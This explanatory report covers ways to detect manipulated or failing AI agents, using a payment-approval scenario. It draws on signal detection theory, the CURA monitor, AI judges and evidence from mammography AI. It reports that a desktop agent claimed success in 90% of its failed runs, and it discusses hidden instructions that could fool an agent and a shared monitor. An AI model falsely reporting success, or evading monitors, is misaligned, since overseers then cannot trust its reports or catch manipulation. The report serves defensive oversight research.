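The benefit is greatest at ε = 1 and 2, where people are least able to help. However, standard adversarial training cut accuracy on ordinary images by more than half. Leaving the bird unaltered during training recovered nearly half of that loss. Printed digits are much easier to tell apart than bird species, so a model that reads invoices might lose far less accuracy. The company would still have to check whether new errors on clean invoices outweigh the attacks the training prevents.

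Results are better on simpler images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Without an attack, the best models score about 100%. The paper predicts that accuracy under attack would rise slowly with larger models and more data, then level off near 90%. In a small test, the researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

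As adversarial training makes a model better at resisting changes that people can't see, attackers have to rely more on changes that alter what people see, like those Gaziv and colleagues made to animal pictures. Those changes may mislead the overseer too. Adversarial training also does nothing about hidden text and offers little assurance against image changes outside the limit used in training.

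### Software that raises the alarm

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent almost never reported when something had gone wrong. The agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71 of them. In 64 of the failures (90%), it finished by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Six of the other failures reached the step limit, and a content filter stopped the seventh. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it. Yet its reasoning contained remarks such as "not working" or "different approach" in 83% of the failed runs, compared with 45% of the successful ones.

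CURA is a program that watches an agent from outside. At every step it measures six things, including how often the agent changes its approach, how much it writes and whether the screen looks as it would in a successful run. It combines them into a score, S, and keeps a running total, W:

W after this step = the larger of 0 and (W before this step + S − 0.5)

During a smooth run, the total, W, keeps dropping back to zero. A series of slightly odd steps raises it, even if no single step would justify an alarm. The alarm sounds when W reaches a set level.

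Kumar and colleagues chose that level using only successful runs. The procedure gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will stay within a stated limit, as long as future runs resemble those used to set the level. The last column shows the median number of steps between the alarm and the end of the run.

| False-alarm limit | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Steps of warning |
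|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

All three rows correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 or 1.4, so moving the limit changes the program's criterion but leaves its sensitivity nearly the same. With a d′ of 1.3, the program would detect about 15% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the 10% limit, an accounts department with 500 payments a day would get about 33 false alarms daily.

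The early warning leaves time to act. When the researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks with the alarm set at the 20% limit, it triggered help from a stronger AI model on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. The researchers caution that 13 of those successes are consistent with ordinary variation between runs.

CURA is a less promising detector of manipulation. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It detected 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where failed runs usually ended quickly and smoothly. In one document task, the agent perfectly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions, and nothing in its behavior revealed the error. An agent misled by a hidden instruction about a supplier's new bank could behave the same way. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that CURA would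 catch an agent trying to evade it. The alarm level also needs resetting when the agent changes, since the false-alarm rate tripled when they switched to a stronger planning model.

### Using one criterion when the alarm sounds and another when it is silent

An alarm changes the odds that a payment is manipulated, so it should change how much further evidence the overseer requires. Under Douer and Meyer's rule, the overseer uses the ordinary formula for the best criterion, but replaces the overall prevalence of manipulation with its probability given that the alarm did or did not sound.

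Suppose one payment in 1,000 is manipulated, and the software flags 90% of manipulated payments and 1% of clean ones. About one in 12 flagged payments is manipulated, compared with about one in 9,900 unflagged ones. As before, stopping a clean payment costs $50 and approving a manipulated one costs $50,000. An overseer with a d′ of 2 should set her criterion (c) at about −2.25 for flagged payments and 1.15 for unflagged ones.

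| Who decides | Manipulations caught | Clean payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 84% | 16% |
| Software alone | 90% | 1% |
| Overseer with two criteria | 94% | 2.5% |

When the software flags a payment, the reviewer should approve it only if it looks unusually safe, which means clearing about one false alarm in ten. If the software doesn't flag a payment, she should stop it only if it looks clearly wrong. The calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the software's.

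In practice, people set the two criteria too close together. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students judged whether each rectangle came from a group of long ones or a group of short ones, as if inspecting factory parts. An automatic aid showed its own classification as a red or green square. The researchers controlled how well both the student and the aid could tell the groups apart.

| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best gap between criteria | Actual gap | Best combined d′ | Actual combined d′ |
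|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The second row matters most for faint manipulations. Students with poor sensitivity and a good aid reached a combined d′ of 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3. They would have done better by following the colored square and ignoring the rectangle. These students had feedback after every trial and a defect rate of 40%. An overseer at work, with less feedback and rarer defects, would have even less chance to learn how far to trust her software.

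Other people trust an aid too much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans, some of which an AI had marked wrongly. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when they didn't see the marks, but only 23% when they did. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

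How the software presents its warnings also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that, in a simulated search for rare cancers, wrong prompts led to more false alarms, but people made fewer overall when prompts were interactive rather than automatic.

The right people can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. The Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorized trading in 2011, and an inquiry found that it had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask when ignoring an alarm is unreasonable. They point out that banks' fraud detectors still produce too many false alarms, and that employees with the final say may worry about losing their supervisor's trust.

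### Evidence from breast screening

The largest field trials of people working with an AI detector are in mammography. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

In the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm. Because the false-alarm rate did not rise, a looser criterion can't explain the extra detections. The rates imply a d′ of about 3.0 with the AI and 2.8 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading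 workload fell by 44%.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial established that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse, but it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of giving high-risk examinations a second reader.

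In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI software. They read each examination before seeing any alarm, which protected their first judgment from the AI's influence. If they called an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

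The alert appeared 2,233 times among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to the diagnosis of a cancer the reader had initially missed. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the study was not randomized, so some of the difference may have other causes.

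The software also labeled some examinations "normal" in advance. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on unlabeled ones. Some of that saving is sensible, since the labeled images were probably easier. If an accounts department labeled payments the same way, an attacker who got a payment labeled normal would also reduce the time staff spent checking it.

CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger test has just begun and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Even a clear success would apply only partly to agents. About six in 1,000 women in the German study had cancer, a far higher rate than is likely for manipulated payments, and tumors don't adapt to the detector as attackers do.

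### When one AI judges another

A company could ask a second AI model to review each of the agent's decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to five models in this role. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements. Half the recommendations were correct, and the others each broke exactly one requirement. The judging model saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation.

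In a September 2026 study that analyzed 4,551 judgments, the researchers varied how much the assistant said about its work. It gave no account, a four-step summary, or a detailed account of checking every requirement. In the detailed account, the assistant claimed to have verified even the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt named its restaurant.

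The judges caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors, however impressive the account, but they also rejected many correct recommendations. False alarms rose most for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. They rose much less for two Anthropic models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Averaged over all five models, sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.4 to 2.7 while the response criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the longer accounts mainly made the judges more willing to reject.

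When excerpts didn't name the restaurant, judges explained about 60% of their false alarms by saying that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding the names eliminated that explanation and lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate for the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Some judges still treated a requirement as broken merely because no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues suggest removing the assistant's account before the judge sees the decision, or having one model check the account and another check the result.

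Confidence ratings would not have helped filter out the mistakes of the worst judge, Qwen3-Next-80B. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

The near-perfect detection rate applies only to errors that the judge can see, because every task with an error displayed a review that disproved the recommendation. The experiment did not test concealed manipulation, where an attacker has hidden or altered the evidence that the judge would need. If the judge for the payment agent sees only a forged invoice and a matching transfer, it may have no more evidence than the overseer does. An AI judge that saw only one screenshot from each of Kumar and colleagues' runs did no better than chance.

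False alarms on this scale would also defeat the purpose of using a judge, which is to reduce the overseer's work. With no account, the five judges had an average false-alarm rate of 39%. At that rate, a judge would stop about 195 of the day's 500 payments and send them to the overseer.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to machine monitors is that they may fail on the same inputs as the agent. A hidden instruction that fools the agent may also fool a monitor that reads the same email, especially if both use the same underlying model. Image attacks also transfer between models. Even at ε = 2, Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations usually influenced a network that wasn't used to create them.

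Shared weaknesses can remove most of the benefit of a second detector. If two detectors each miss a proportion p of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the proportion that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, independent detectors together miss 1% of attacks. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 5.5%.

Breast screening provides evidence that machines and people can miss the same things. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newest version of one AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The previous version's figures were 87.1% and 45.0%, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that people were already finding. For some interval cancers, there may be nothing on the images to detect. Radiologists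 who reexamined 46 of them for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* judged that 41% had not been visible on the original images.

A common approach is to combine detectors that work in different ways. A persuasive email can't change the result of a program that compares an account number with the company's records. People can also add variety. *Deepfake detection* (2020) tested people and two algorithms on 120 videos, half of them with a swapped face, and the algorithms struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) cites a study in which people and an algorithm were about equally accurate but were fooled by different features, and people did better after seeing the algorithm's result.

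Every added detector brings more false alarms. If any one of three detectors can stop a payment, and each has an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, they stop about 3% of clean payments. A person can then review the flagged cases. Reviewers seem willing to contradict a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

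Reviewing only flagged payments also eases the problem of rare targets. In the example with two criteria, one flagged payment in 12 is manipulated, a far higher share than the overseer would see if she read every payment.

But she would never see an attack that all the detectors missed. In the German study, radiologists still read the examinations that the AI had labeled normal, and they found 20 cancers in them. A company could likewise have its overseer check a random sample of unflagged payments, though she would need a large one. If the software misses ten manipulations among 100,000 payments a year, a 1% sample would include one of them only about once in ten years.
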